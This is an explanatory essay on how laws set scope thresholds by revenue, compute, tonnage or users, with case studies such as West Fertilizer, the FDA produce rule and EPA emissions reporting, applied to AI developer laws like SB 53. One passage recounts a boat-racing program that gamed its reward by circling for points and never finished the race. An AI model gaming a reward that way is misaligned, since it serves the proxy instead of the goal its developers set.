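# Revenue and Value Thresholds in Regulation, and How to Set Them for AI Developers

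## What a regulatory threshold measures

Many laws apply to only some of the firms engaged in the activity they regulate. A scope threshold is the measured line that determines whether a law, or a stricter part of it, applies to an actor. Legislators have set such thresholds in tons of chemicals, numbers of users, bank assets, merger prices and annual sales. A value threshold is stated in money, and a revenue threshold is a value threshold set on a firm's annual gross revenue. A physical threshold is stated in tons, units or another measure of material output or stock. The choice of measure matters because the harm a law is meant to address may not rise and fall with the quantity measured. Lawmakers now use revenue thresholds to decide which developers of advanced AI have the heaviest duties, although a developer can build a powerful model before it has much revenue.

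In an older case, a fire on April 17, 2013, at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm-chemical retailer in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site, according to the *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The CSB estimated insurance-related losses at around $230 million, and the company carried $1 million of insurance. The losses were more than fifty times its 2012 sales, which the trade magazine CropLife put at $4 million in *The Lingering Aftershocks From West Fertilizer*.

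The Process Safety Management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to analyze the hazards of any process that involves a listed chemical above a set quantity. For anhydrous ammonia, another fertilizer, the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and West held 34,000. The standard did not apply, however, because retail facilities are exempt. Since 1992, OSHA had treated as retail any establishment that got more than half its income from direct sales to end users, and West sold mostly to farmers, who are end users.

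OSHA's prototype of a retail facility was the gasoline station, according to the D.C. Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court that later reviewed the exemption. In the preamble to the standard, OSHA also referred to chemicals sold in small packages. It was therefore using the source of a firm's income as a proxy for small packages, and small packages as a proxy for low danger. Neither proxy worked for a dealer with bulk tanks.

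West's exemption depended on the source of its income, not the amount, but a revenue threshold of, say, $10 million would also have exempted the company, whatever it stored. OSHA had never listed ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, so the standard could have applied only to the ammonia nearby. The CSB argues that a hazard analysis of the ammonia would probably have drawn attention to the nitrate warehouse and might have led to safeguards. That is a fair inference, but it relies on a guess about what a small retailer would have done with a mandatory study.

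West had an exemption, which frees an actor from all of a law's duties. A tier is a set of duties that applies only above a given threshold, in addition to the duties that apply below it. A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for what a law is meant to address, as income share was for danger at West. Coverage is the share of actors, output or harm that falls within a law's scope. These shares can differ widely. For example, a law that binds one firm in ten may cover nine-tenths of an industry's output and still miss much of the harm.

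### Five families of measure

Revenue, assets and prices are the easiest things to check. A firm already keeps accounts for its owners, lenders and the tax authority, and a regulator with no technical staff can read them. The regulator must still decide which income counts. OSHA (2005) was asked whether its retail test covered all of an establishment's sales or only sales of the covered chemical, and its letter answered in terms of the covered chemical. Revenue tracks harm when each unit sold adds to the damage. Otherwise it mainly tracks a firm's ability to pay for compliance. Dangerous stock held in a warehouse and dangerous products given away for free add nothing to revenue.

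Inputs are what goes into a product, such as spending or, for AI, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Spending is measured in dollars, like revenue, but a firm with no customers can still spend $1 billion. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending as an illustration. Once the law defines which research counts, accountants can calculate whether a firm meets such a threshold.

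Training compute is more technical but still fairly easy to establish. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), Charlie Bullock and colleagues note that developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a law will apply to them, and that capability tends to rise with it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and Bullock and colleagues warn that a definition built on nested proxies can easily stop serving its purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that counting compute will stay simple. They ask whether the total should include the operations that generate synthetic training data, and whether work repeated after a failed run restarts from an earlier checkpoint should count twice. They also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost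 certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California legislators had proposed that year.

An inspector can check a physical quantity by visiting the site and reading a gauge. The quantity tracks harm closely as long as each pound carries about the same danger, which is why chemical rules set a separate threshold for each substance. The weakness of these rules is that they miss dangerous substances that aren't listed. West had between 80,000 and 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate on hand, but no amount would have triggered OSHA's standard because the substance wasn't on its list. The CSB found that OSHA had considered adding it in the late 1990s but dropped the idea because it lacked resources and had other priorities. AI has little that can be weighed, and the nearest equivalent is the size of a computing cluster, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (since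 revoked) also used as a ground for reporting.

The number of users measures reach. Firms usually have this figure, but outsiders must rely on them for it. The EU AI Act lists registered users among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Bullock and colleagues think deployment context is not enough on its own, but is useful where harm grows in proportion to users. For example, a flaw in a system that hundreds of millions of people rely on does damage on that scale. But one user is enough to cause serious harm if a model helps them build a biological weapon.

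A direct measure of hazard or capability tracks harm most closely but takes the most work to establish. For chemicals, laboratories can determine toxicity and flammability. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 attempted something similar for AI by describing models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Testers estimate such abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, but good benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to create. Testers also get the results only after training, which is too late for a rule about training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer into the rule's scope, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

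Usually, the easier a measure is to use, the less directly it tracks the harm. Physical quantity is the exception because it is both easy to use and closely tied to the harm, but AI regulators can use it less than any other type of measure.

### Exemption, trigger and error

A firm that is fully exempt from a law owes the regulator nothing under that law, and the regulator may know nothing about the firm. A firm in a lighter tier still has the basic duties, though press accounts often describe both arrangements as relief for small firms. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses tiers, so developers below its revenue threshold have only the lighter duties. A firm exempt from one law may still have duties under another. OSHA's standard did not apply to West, but the company still had to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency, which fined it $2,300 in 2006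 for problems that included filing late, as CropLife reported.

A law can also base its trigger on either the firm or the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare American financial regulation, in which duties often depend on traits of the institution such as its size, with drug regulation, which evaluates each drug separately. They prefer firm-based triggers for frontier AI because models change faster than the companies that make them, and because some risks, such as poorly protected algorithmic secrets, are not tied to any single model. A revenue threshold is always firm-based. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead based its duties on the compute used to train a particular model. The trigger does not determine what the law requires. For example, a legislature could identify a developer by one very large model and then regulate security across the whole company.

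Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a trigger set on the largest firms could miss dangerous models from developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Such a rule is underinclusive, meaning that it leaves out actors it was meant to cover. An overinclusive rule covers actors it was meant to leave alone. These terms come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Which way a threshold errs depends on the purpose of the law. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, applies the terms in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* to H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule exists only to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because most speakers are not in vehicles.

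Drafters can favor one error or the other by how they combine thresholds. An either-or trigger applies when an actor meets any one threshold, and a both-and trigger applies only when the actor meets all of them. SB 1047 switched from an either-or trigger to a both-and trigger within a few months. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, in order to catch capable models that needed less compute. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At 2024 prices the cost condition made no difference, since a run of that size already cost more than that. But as Bullock and colleagues explain, it could have excluded more and more large models as compute got cheaper.

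### Whether the proxy holds

Using a proxy is not a fault in itself. Schauer gives the example of a speed limit. Drivers and police can apply a limit of 55 miles per hour far more easily than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who reject compute thresholds, also say that the use of a proxy is "in itself, no objection." A critic of a threshold has to show that the proxy does not follow the harm now, or that it will stop doing so after firms and technology have adjusted.

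OSHA's income test fails on the first question because, even when it was new, it did not separate bulk dealers from gasoline stations. Other rules work at first and become less effective over time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules that rely unsuccessfully on a proxy term or metric, an idea borrowed from AI research. In 2016, a team at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The program steered in tight circles, collecting bonuses and hitting other boats, and never finished the race.

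American export controls on supercomputers failed more slowly. The government wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Commercial computers soon passed that threshold, and the controls began to hurt American exporters without keeping much computing power from anyone. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original value. Raising it reduced overinclusion for a few years at a time. But by 2000 engineers had learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so buyers could exceed any threshold by combining machines that fell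 below it. The government kept the metric until 2006. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the metric had by then borne no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

A fixed training compute threshold has the same problem in two ways, because it becomes cheaper to reach while models trained below it become more capable. The cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. A revenue threshold has the advantage that faster chips do not by themselves change a firm's revenue. However, inflation lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms each year, and technical progress reduces the revenue a firm needs before it can build something dangerous.

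Firms adjust too, as Nvidia did when it modified its AI chips to fit within the American export limits of 2022. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the usual remedy of replacing each metric as it fails, and calls for oversight that can detect when its own measures are becoming less accurate. But a regulator that detects a faulty measure may still be unable to fix it. After the explosion in Texas, OSHA knew what was wrong with its income test, and in July 2015 it withdrew the test by memorandum. According to the fertilizer industry, the change would have brought more than 3,800 retail facilities under the standard. The D.C. Circuit found the change unlawful the next year, as the lawyer Matthew Deffebach reported in *DC Circuit Court Finds OSHA's Change to Process Safety Management Standard's Retail Exemption Is Unlawful* (2016).

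### Terms for AI developers

A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. In SB 53, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, so the developer may earn nothing from copies that others run and may be unable to count their users. Revenue commonly means either booked revenue, which is what a firm records over a year, or an annualized run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing firm, the run rate is much higher than booked revenue. Suppose a developer earns $5 million in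 January and each month's revenue is $5 million higher than the last, reaching $60 million in December. Its run rate at the end of the year is $720 million, but its booked revenue is $390 million. Under a law that uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, it stays below a $500 million threshold for the whole of the following year, however much it earns in that year.

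## How much harm a value threshold leaves uncovered

A value threshold has three coverage figures: one for firms, one for revenue and one for harm. Suppose that firm i has annual revenue rᵢ and causes harm hᵢ, and that a law applies to every firm with revenue of at least T. Then:

- Share of firms covered = number of firms with rᵢ ≥ T ÷ number of all firms
- Share of revenue covered = sum of rᵢ for firms with rᵢ ≥ T ÷ sum of rᵢ for all firms
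- Share of harm covered = sum of hᵢ for firms with rᵢ ≥ T ÷ sum of hᵢ for all firms

A regulator can work out the first two from company accounts. The third takes a measurement of harm at every firm, including the exempt ones, which may report nothing. The three figures can be far apart, as in this invented industry of five plants:

| Plant | Revenue | Emissions | Emissions per $1 million of revenue |
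|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 million | 50 tons | 0.06 tons |
| B | $300 million | 30 tons | 0.10 tons |
| C | $80 million | 10 tons | 0.13 tons |
| D | $20 million | 200 tons | 10 tons |
| E | $5 million | 10 tons | 2 tons |

A revenue threshold of $100 million covers A and B, or 2 of the 5 plants. Together they earn $1,200 million of the industry's $1,305 million, which is 92 percent, but they emit only 80 of its 300 tons, which is 27 percent. Lowering the threshold to $50 million adds plant C and raises the share of emissions only to 30 percent. At $20 million the threshold reaches plant D and covers 97 percent of emissions, but by then it applies to four plants out of five. A physical threshold of 30 tons covers A, B and D, with 93 percent of emissions. (All these figures assume that no plant changes its size or output to stay below a threshold.)

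The gap between 92 and 27 percent comes from differences in harm per dollar:

Share of harm covered = share of revenue covered × (harm per dollar at covered firms ÷ harm per dollar at all firms)

Plants A and B emit 0.067 tons per $1 million of revenue, which is 29 percent of the industry-wide rate of 0.23 tons. They earn 92 percent of the industry's revenue, so they produce 27 percent of its emissions.

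A value threshold works when harm per dollar of sales is roughly even across firms. If it is exactly even, the share of harm covered equals the share of revenue covered wherever the legislature sets the threshold. For any one threshold, it is enough that the firms below it cause about as much harm per dollar, on average, as the firms above it. If the large firms cause more harm per dollar, the threshold covers a larger share of harm than of revenue.

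The less revenue a threshold exempts, the more harm per dollar exempt firms can cause before a large share of total harm goes uncovered. If exempt firms earn a share u of all revenue and cause k times as much harm per dollar as covered firms, the share of harm left uncovered is ku ÷ (ku + 1 − u). With 8 percent of revenue exempt, as in the example, 15 percent of emissions would be uncovered if exempt plants emitted twice as much per dollar as covered plants. The exempt plants in the table emit 31 times as much per dollar, which leaves 73 percent of emissions uncovered.

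### Sales thresholds for produce farms

The Produce Safety Rule, which the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2015, sets standards for water, soil treatments, workers' hygiene and equipment on farms that grow fruit and vegetables. It has two thresholds based on average sales over three years. The lower one excludes farms with no more than $25,000 a year in produce sales. The FDA chose that threshold itself, according to *Understanding Small Farm Exemptions Under FSMA's Produce Safety Rule* in the trade outlet Food Safety News.

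The higher threshold comes from the Tester-Hagan amendment. Senators Jon Tester of Montana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina won it as a late concession before the Food Safety Modernization Act passed in 2010, according to Food Safety News' *More food producers exempt from FSMA under Tester-Hagan* (2018). The amendment gives a farm a "qualified exemption" if it sells less than $500,000 of food a year and more than half of those sales go to consumers, or to restaurants and food shops in the same state or within 275 miles. An exempt farm still has some labeling and record-keeping duties, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption if investigators link the farm to an outbreak.

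The $500,000 threshold is based on sales of all food, while the $25,000 threshold is based only on sales of produce. The FDA first proposed using sales of all food for the $25,000 threshold too, but changed this after commenters objected that a small strawberry operation on a large farm could come under the rule because of the farm's other sales.

FDA's *Standards for the Growing, Harvesting, Packing and Holding of Produce*, the impact analysis for the 2015 rule, has figures for 121,116 farms, not counting those that grow sprouts:

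| Group of farms | Share of farms | Share of produce acres |
|---|---|---|
| Produce sales up to $25,000 | 62% | 5% |
| Produce sales up to $250,000 | 87% | 17% |
| Produce sales up to $500,000 | 92% | 24% |
| Eligible for the qualified exemption | 18% | 3% |
| Covered by the rule | 29% | 70% |

The amendment exempts about 3,300 farms that would otherwise be regulated, fewer than the table suggests. Of the 21,666 farms eligible for its exemption, the other 18,381 sell so little produce that the $25,000 threshold already excludes them.

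The 70 percent in the last row is a share of all produce land, including land whose crops are outside the rule for reasons unrelated to farm size. Some of these crops, such as potatoes, are rarely eaten raw, and others go to processors who kill the bacteria. Excluding that land, the rule covers 94 percent of produce acres. The share of farms covered was expected to be much smaller. When the FDA proposed the rule, it estimated that 149,561 of 190,111 farms would be outside it, which Food Safety News reported under the headline "Nearly 80 percent of produce growers to be exempt from new food safety rule."

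To estimate the exempt farms' share of illness from their share of land, the FDA assumed that a unit of output carries the same risk on a small farm as on a large one growing the same crop. On that assumption, the exempt farms account for 5.8 percent of the illnesses that the rule could otherwise address. The assumption is the condition of even harm applied to output instead of dollars. The FDA did not measure whether it holds, and said only that it had no evidence of a difference in either direction.

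Tester said in 2010 that "dangerous foodborne outbreaks don't start with family agriculture," as Food Quality & Safety reported. Food Safety News wrote in *Powerful coalition gains exemption for small farmers* that scientific evidence did not support the belief that small farms don't make large numbers of people sick. A single farm with few customers can't sicken many people at once, but tens of thousands of such farms could together cause as much illness per pound of lettuce as a few giant ones.

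Even so, the FDA's assumption could be quite wrong and the rule would still cover most of the illnesses. If exempt farms were twice as risky per acre as covered farms, they would account for 11 percent of the illnesses. If they were ten times as risky, they would account for 38 percent. The rule would miss half of the illnesses only if exempt farms were about sixteen times as risky, and nothing in the FDA's analysis suggests a gap that large. The exemptions therefore look tolerable for ordinary foodborne illness.

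Acreage may be a better guide than sales to the risk that the threshold leaves uncovered. The farms below $25,000 averaged $6,539 in produce sales, or about $490 million in total. That is a little over 1 percent of the FDA's $38 billion figure for all produce sold in the United States, but the same farms have 5 percent of the acres. The comparison is rough because the $38 billion may include imports. If risk follows acreage, a regulator who looked only at sales would underestimate that risk.

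The FDA expected the rule's controls to reduce the risk of contamination on covered farms by about 56 percent. With 94 percent coverage, the rule would therefore prevent about 53 percent of the illnesses, and extending it to every exempt farm would add only about three percentage points.

Both exemptions remain in place in 2026, and the FDA adjusts their thresholds for inflation. The $25,000 threshold is now $34,324 (NC State Extension, *Produce Safety Rule*), and the $500,000 threshold is now $686,476 (FDA, *FSMA Inflation Adjusted Cut Offs*). The FDA has also revised the rule's requirements for water used before harvest, with later compliance dates for smaller farms (The Packer, *FDA publishes final rule on agricultural water*).

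### Tonnage thresholds for greenhouse gases

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar choice in 2009, when it decided which facilities had to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It could set the threshold in the same unit as the harm: metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which expresses every gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) compares four thresholds, with costs in 2006 dollars:

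| Threshold (tons a year) | Facilities reporting | Emissions reported (million tons) | Share of U.S. emissions | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54,229 | 3,926 | 56% | $398 million |
| 10,000 | 16,718 | 3,861 | 55% | $160 million |
| 25,000 | 10,152 | 3,827 | 54% | $132 million |
| 100,000 | 6,269 | 3,738 | 53% | $88 million |

The EPA set its emissions reporting threshold at 25,000 tons. A threshold of 1,000 tons would have covered another 44,000 facilities and tripled the cost, but raised reported emissions by less than 3 percent. The extra facilities emit about 2,200 tons each on average, compared with about 377,000 tons for those above the chosen threshold. The EPA calculated that each additional ton reported would have cost $2.70, compared with an average of 3 cents per ton at the 25,000-ton threshold.

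Nearly half of U.S. emissions are outside the program at every threshold. Much of this gap comes from vehicles and other mobile sources, which no threshold for facilities could cover and which the EPA lists at 2,103 million tons. The totals also hide differences between industries. Under the rule's hybrid design, several industries, including power plants, oil refineries and cement works, must report whatever their tonnage. Power plants alone add 2,262 million tons to every row of the table, which makes the rows look more alike than they otherwise would.

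The choice of threshold matters much more in smaller industries. At 25,000 tons, 13 of the country's 27 lead producers have to report, and they emit 93 percent of the industry's total. At 100,000 tons, none would have to report. Emissions from livestock manure are even harder to cover because they come from a very large number of farms. A threshold of 1,000 tons would cover 10,577 of 329,304 operations and 92 percent of their emissions, while a threshold of 25,000 tons would cover 107 operations and 8 percent.

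A physical threshold can thus miss most of an industry's harm when thousands of small sources share it, even if the threshold measures the harm itself. It works better where a few large sources do most of the damage, as with lead. A revenue threshold for the same industries would have the same weakness and would also miss any heavy emitter with low sales, like plant D.

But tonnage is more expensive to establish than revenue. EPA (2014) said that about 30,000 facilities would have to estimate their emissions for the agency to find the roughly 10,100 that had to report. The EPA's 2009 analysis estimated that these checks would cost exempt facilities $17 million in the first year, or 13 percent of the program's total. With a revenue threshold, most of these facilities could have checked their accounts instead.

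In September 2025 the EPA proposed permanently ending the program's reporting duties for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The repeal is not final, so the duties still apply to more than 8,000 facilities. On October 14, 2026, the agency postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions a second time, to March 10, 2027, and two environmental groups sued over the delay eight days later, according to The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). Washington State, by contrast, lowered its reporting threshold for electric power companies from 10,000 tons to anything above zero, starting with 2027 emissions.

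### Rare catastrophes

Emissions and most foodborne illnesses add up from many sources, so an average describes them fairly well, but a single outbreak can cause most of the deaths from contaminated produce. The FDA recorded 69 outbreaks between 2003 and 2012, with 7,050 illnesses and 46 deaths. One outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, from melons caused 147 of the illnesses (2 percent) and 33 of the deaths (72 percent). The agency's table does not give the size of the farm, so the outbreak is no evidence against small farms. But a rule that exempted the source of those melons could have covered at most 28 percent of the decade's deaths, however much farmland it covered.

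In the same data, the share of harm left uncovered depends heavily on whether harm is measured in cases or in cost. The FDA values an average case of listeria at about $1.6 million, counting lost life and suffering, and a case of salmonella at about $6,000. Among illnesses with a known pathogen from covered produce other than sprouts, listeria accounts for 0.5 percent of cases and 55 percent of the cost. A count of cases would therefore greatly understate the harm left uncovered by an exemption that mainly missed listeria.

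For a disaster that may never happen, the harm in the formula has to be expected harm, which is the probability of the event in a given year multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose an industry has ten firms with sales of $1 billion each and ninety with sales of $10 million each, and every firm causes routine harm worth 1 percent of its sales. A revenue threshold of $100 million therefore covers 92 percent of both revenue and harm.

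Suppose one of the ninety small firms also has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost $20 billion. Its expected harm from that accident is $200 million a year, almost twice the whole industry's routine harm of $109 million. The threshold now covers only 32 percent of expected harm. Ten years of accident records would probably not include such an accident, because there is about a 90 percent chance that none would happen in that time. A regulator who checked the threshold against those records would find that it covered 92 percent of the harm.

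The loss has to be very large for this to matter. A 1 percent annual chance of a loss like the $230 million at West would lower coverage of harm in the example only from 92 to 90 percent. The possible loss would have to be about $9 billion to lower coverage to half. A threshold that exempts a firm like West may still be bad, because high average coverage nationally doesn't protect the people who live next to the warehouse, but that objection is about who bears the risk.

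Large firms may also carry most of the catastrophic risk, since they tend to run more sites and hold bigger stocks. If the chance and size of disasters grow in proportion to sales, a revenue threshold covers disasters as well as it covers routine harm. Whether disasters grow this way depends on what limits the worst case. Sales limit how many people contaminated food can harm, because a farm that sells $10,000 of lettuce a year cannot poison a million people with it. The worst case for stored explosives depends instead on how much is in the warehouse and how many people live nearby.

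Past accidents are usually too few to show how much harm firms below a threshold could do, so a regulator has to estimate the largest loss that any one of them could plausibly cause. Covering 99 percent of revenue limits that loss only if the harm a firm can cause is tied to its sales. Low sales did not limit the damage at West, and they may not limit it for an AI developer that has trained a dangerous model but has few customers.

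## Why small firms are exempted, and how firms respond

Legislators exempt small firms mainly because complying with a rule has fixed costs, these costs weigh more on small firms, small firms do little harm in total, and regulators can't monitor every firm. Investors make similar arguments for revenue thresholds in AI laws. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford 2004) puts the four reasons into a cost-benefit model, partly in reply to Richard Pierce's 1998 article *Small Is Not Beautiful*, which argued against special treatment for small firms.

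### Fixed costs

Some compliance costs are the same for small and large firms, so small firms pay more relative to their size. A factory pays the same to install a scrubber that cleans its smokestack gas, however much gas passes through it. A company that sells shares to the public has to prepare much the same disclosure document whether it wants to raise $1 million or $100 million. Every firm also has to find out what a rule requires and whether it applies. Bradford cites a jewelry company with 90 employees, whose vice-president told a Senate committee that it had spent $4,000, or about $44 per employee, rewriting its job descriptions and application form because of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The same work would cost a company with 9,000 employees about 44 cents per employee.

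The benefit of a rule, by contrast, grows with the amount of activity it controls. If both the benefit and the variable part of the cost are proportional to size, Bradford's model is:

- Cost of regulating a firm = F + a × size
- Benefit of regulating it = b × size
- Exempt the firm if size < F ÷ (b − a)

Suppose a pollution rule costs each plant $100,000 a year plus $2 per ton of output, and prevents $7 of harm per ton. The threshold should then be 100,000 ÷ (7 − 2), or 20,000 tons. Regulating a plant that makes 10,000 tons would cost $120,000 and prevent only $70,000 of harm.

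This argument rests on costs and benefits, not on sympathy for small firms. Bradford says a rule should apply even to a firm it will put out of business if the benefit exceeds the cost, including the cost of closing. In his example, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule whose benefit is 90 per firm. If the firms stay separate, it is better to exempt them. But suppose they could merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm would pay 350 to comply, for the same total benefit of 450. Then it is better to regulate the five firms and let them combine, because the benefit exceeds the total cost by 50.

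The evidence that small firms pay more to comply with regulation, relative to their size, is fairly good but messy. Bradford cites an estimate by Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins that firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms. Many such figures come from surveys of the firms themselves, which have a political reason to exaggerate. Agencies have a political reason to understate costs, so their forecasts may be too low. Existing exemptions also distort the comparison, because a small firm with lighter duties reports lower costs. In 1986, William Brock and David Evans found no substantial economies of scale in pollution control and suggested exemptions and weak enforcement as the explanation.

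More recent work shows a more complicated pattern. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang found that the share of labor costs firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees, where it is 40 to 50 percent higher than at the smallest firms, and then falls. The share may rise because firms lose their exemptions as they grow. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2022), in *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size*, found that a 10 percent increase in an industry's federal restrictions was associated with a 0.5 percent fall in the number of firms of every size and a 0.6 percent fall in employment at small firms only. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, a literature survey for the Australian Treasury, conclude that rules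 requiring the same of every firm burden small firms more, relative to their size.

### Harm from small firms

Pierce mainly objects that small firms cause more than their share of the harm rules are meant to prevent. He concedes that exemptions explain part of this, but he thinks it would be true without them. Some evidence supports him. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found in 2000 that American air quality rules had encouraged the growth of small, dirty plants that regulators rarely inspected. But we can't tell from their finding how those plants would have behaved under the same scrutiny as large ones.

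Bradford replies that Pierce's claim would justify lowering the threshold but not removing it. If the pollution rule prevented $12 of harm per ton at small plants instead of $7, the threshold would fall from 20,000 to 10,000 tons. It could not fall to zero, because the rule would prevent almost no harm at a plant that makes almost nothing, and the plant would still have to pay the $100,000.

Bradford's argument for exempting small firms holds if size means the activity that does the harm. He says size should be measured by something that the rule's benefits rise with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or emissions for a pollution rule. He would accept sales as a proxy for pollution where pollution closely follows output and output closely follows sales. Where sales don't track the harm, his argument fails. Suppose a firm with no revenue has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a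 $1 billion accident, and a rule that costs it $100,000 would halve that chance. The rule would reduce expected harm by $500,000 a year, but no revenue threshold above zero would apply it to this firm.

### Enforcement and liability

Exempting small firms lets an agency watch the remaining firms more closely. The agency's direct savings are small, though, compared with what firms spend on compliance. Bradford cites an estimate from 2000 that put the cost of complying with federal rules at $758 billion and the agencies' enforcement costs at $18.8 billion. An exemption also creates work, because the agency has to check which firms qualify and firms have to find out whether they do, as with the EPA's greenhouse gas threshold. In Bradford's model, the costs of this work lower the best threshold, and if they are high enough there should be no exemption at all.

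A lighter tier can also reduce the number of firms that need a full exemption. Suppose the legislature adds a basic tier to the pollution rule that costs a plant $10,000 plus 50 cents per ton and prevents $3 of harm per ton. The basic tier is worth applying at 4,000 tons or more. The full rule produces a larger net benefit than the basic tier only above 36,000 tons, so plants between 4,000 and 36,000 tons should have the basic duties.

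Another way to deal with small firms is to rely on the courts to make them pay for the harm they do. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the damages. West Fertilizer's insurance, for example, covered only a tiny fraction of the losses from the explosion. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $200 million loss. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the firm can expect to lose at most $50,000. It would save money by not buying a $100,000 safeguard that eliminated the risk.

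Some firms may stay small to limit their liability. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that the number of small companies had increased greatly in hazardous industries exposed to liability. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that weak liability is a standard argument for regulation, yet the firms it fits best are often exempt. This seriously weakens the case for exemption. The courts may be an adequate substitute for a rule when the harm is routine and a small firm can pay for it, but they are a poor substitute when a disaster would bankrupt the firm many times over.

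### Kaplow's model

Bradford mostly takes a firm's size as given. Kaplow, a Harvard economist and legal scholar, lets firms choose how much to produce once they know where the threshold is. His model has four parts:

1. Firms differ in efficiency. A firm of type γ has production costs proportional to γ, so a low γ means an efficient firm. The regulator can see a firm's output but not its γ.
2. Every unit of output does harm. Regulation reduces the harm per unit but does not eliminate it.
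3. A regulated firm pays a fixed compliance cost K plus k for each unit.
4. The rule applies only to firms whose output is above an exemption level, which makes it a physical threshold.

In a simplified case, each unit sells for $10, it costs γq²/2 to produce q units, K is $10, k is $2 and firms are exempt up to 20 units. An unregulated firm expands until the next unit costs $10 to make, which happens at 10/γ units. A regulated firm stops at 8/γ, because $2 of each sale goes to compliance. Three firms would face these choices:

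| γ | With no rule | Regulated | Exempt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 units, $500 profit | 80 units, $310 | 20 units, $180 | Regulated |
| 0.25 | 40 units, $200 profit | 32 units, $118 | 20 units, $150 | Exempt, at the threshold |
| 0.80 | 12.5 units, $62.50 profit | 10 units, $30 | 12.5 units, $62.50 | Exempt, below the threshold |

The most efficient firms, with γ below about 0.185, accept regulation and make more than 43 units. Firms with γ between 0.185 and 0.5 make exactly 20 units. Firms with γ above 0.5 would make fewer than 20 units anyway, so the rule doesn't change their output. No firm makes between 21 and 43 units, because at those sizes the extra sales don't cover the cost of compliance.

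Kaplow shows that this clustering can either raise or lower harm. Suppose the firm with γ of 0.25 produces 32 units when regulated, each doing $1 of harm, for a total of $32. If it cuts output to 20 units to qualify for the exemption, and each exempt unit does $3 of harm, the total rises to $60. If each exempt unit does only $1.50 of harm, the total falls to $30, because the drop in output outweighs the extra harm per unit.

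Kaplow's test also counts profits. If each exempt unit does $3 of harm, the firm's move adds $28 of harm but raises its profit by $32, so society gains $4. At $5 of harm per unit, the move would add $68 of harm for the same increase in profit, and society would lose $36.

Some of the clustered firms produce more than they would under a rule without exemptions. For example, a firm with γ of 0.45 would make about 18 units if regulated, but makes 20 when exempt, so both its output and its harm per unit are higher. An exemption also lets some firms that couldn't cover K stay in business. In this example, those are the firms with γ above 3.2.

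### Compliance costs and the best exemption

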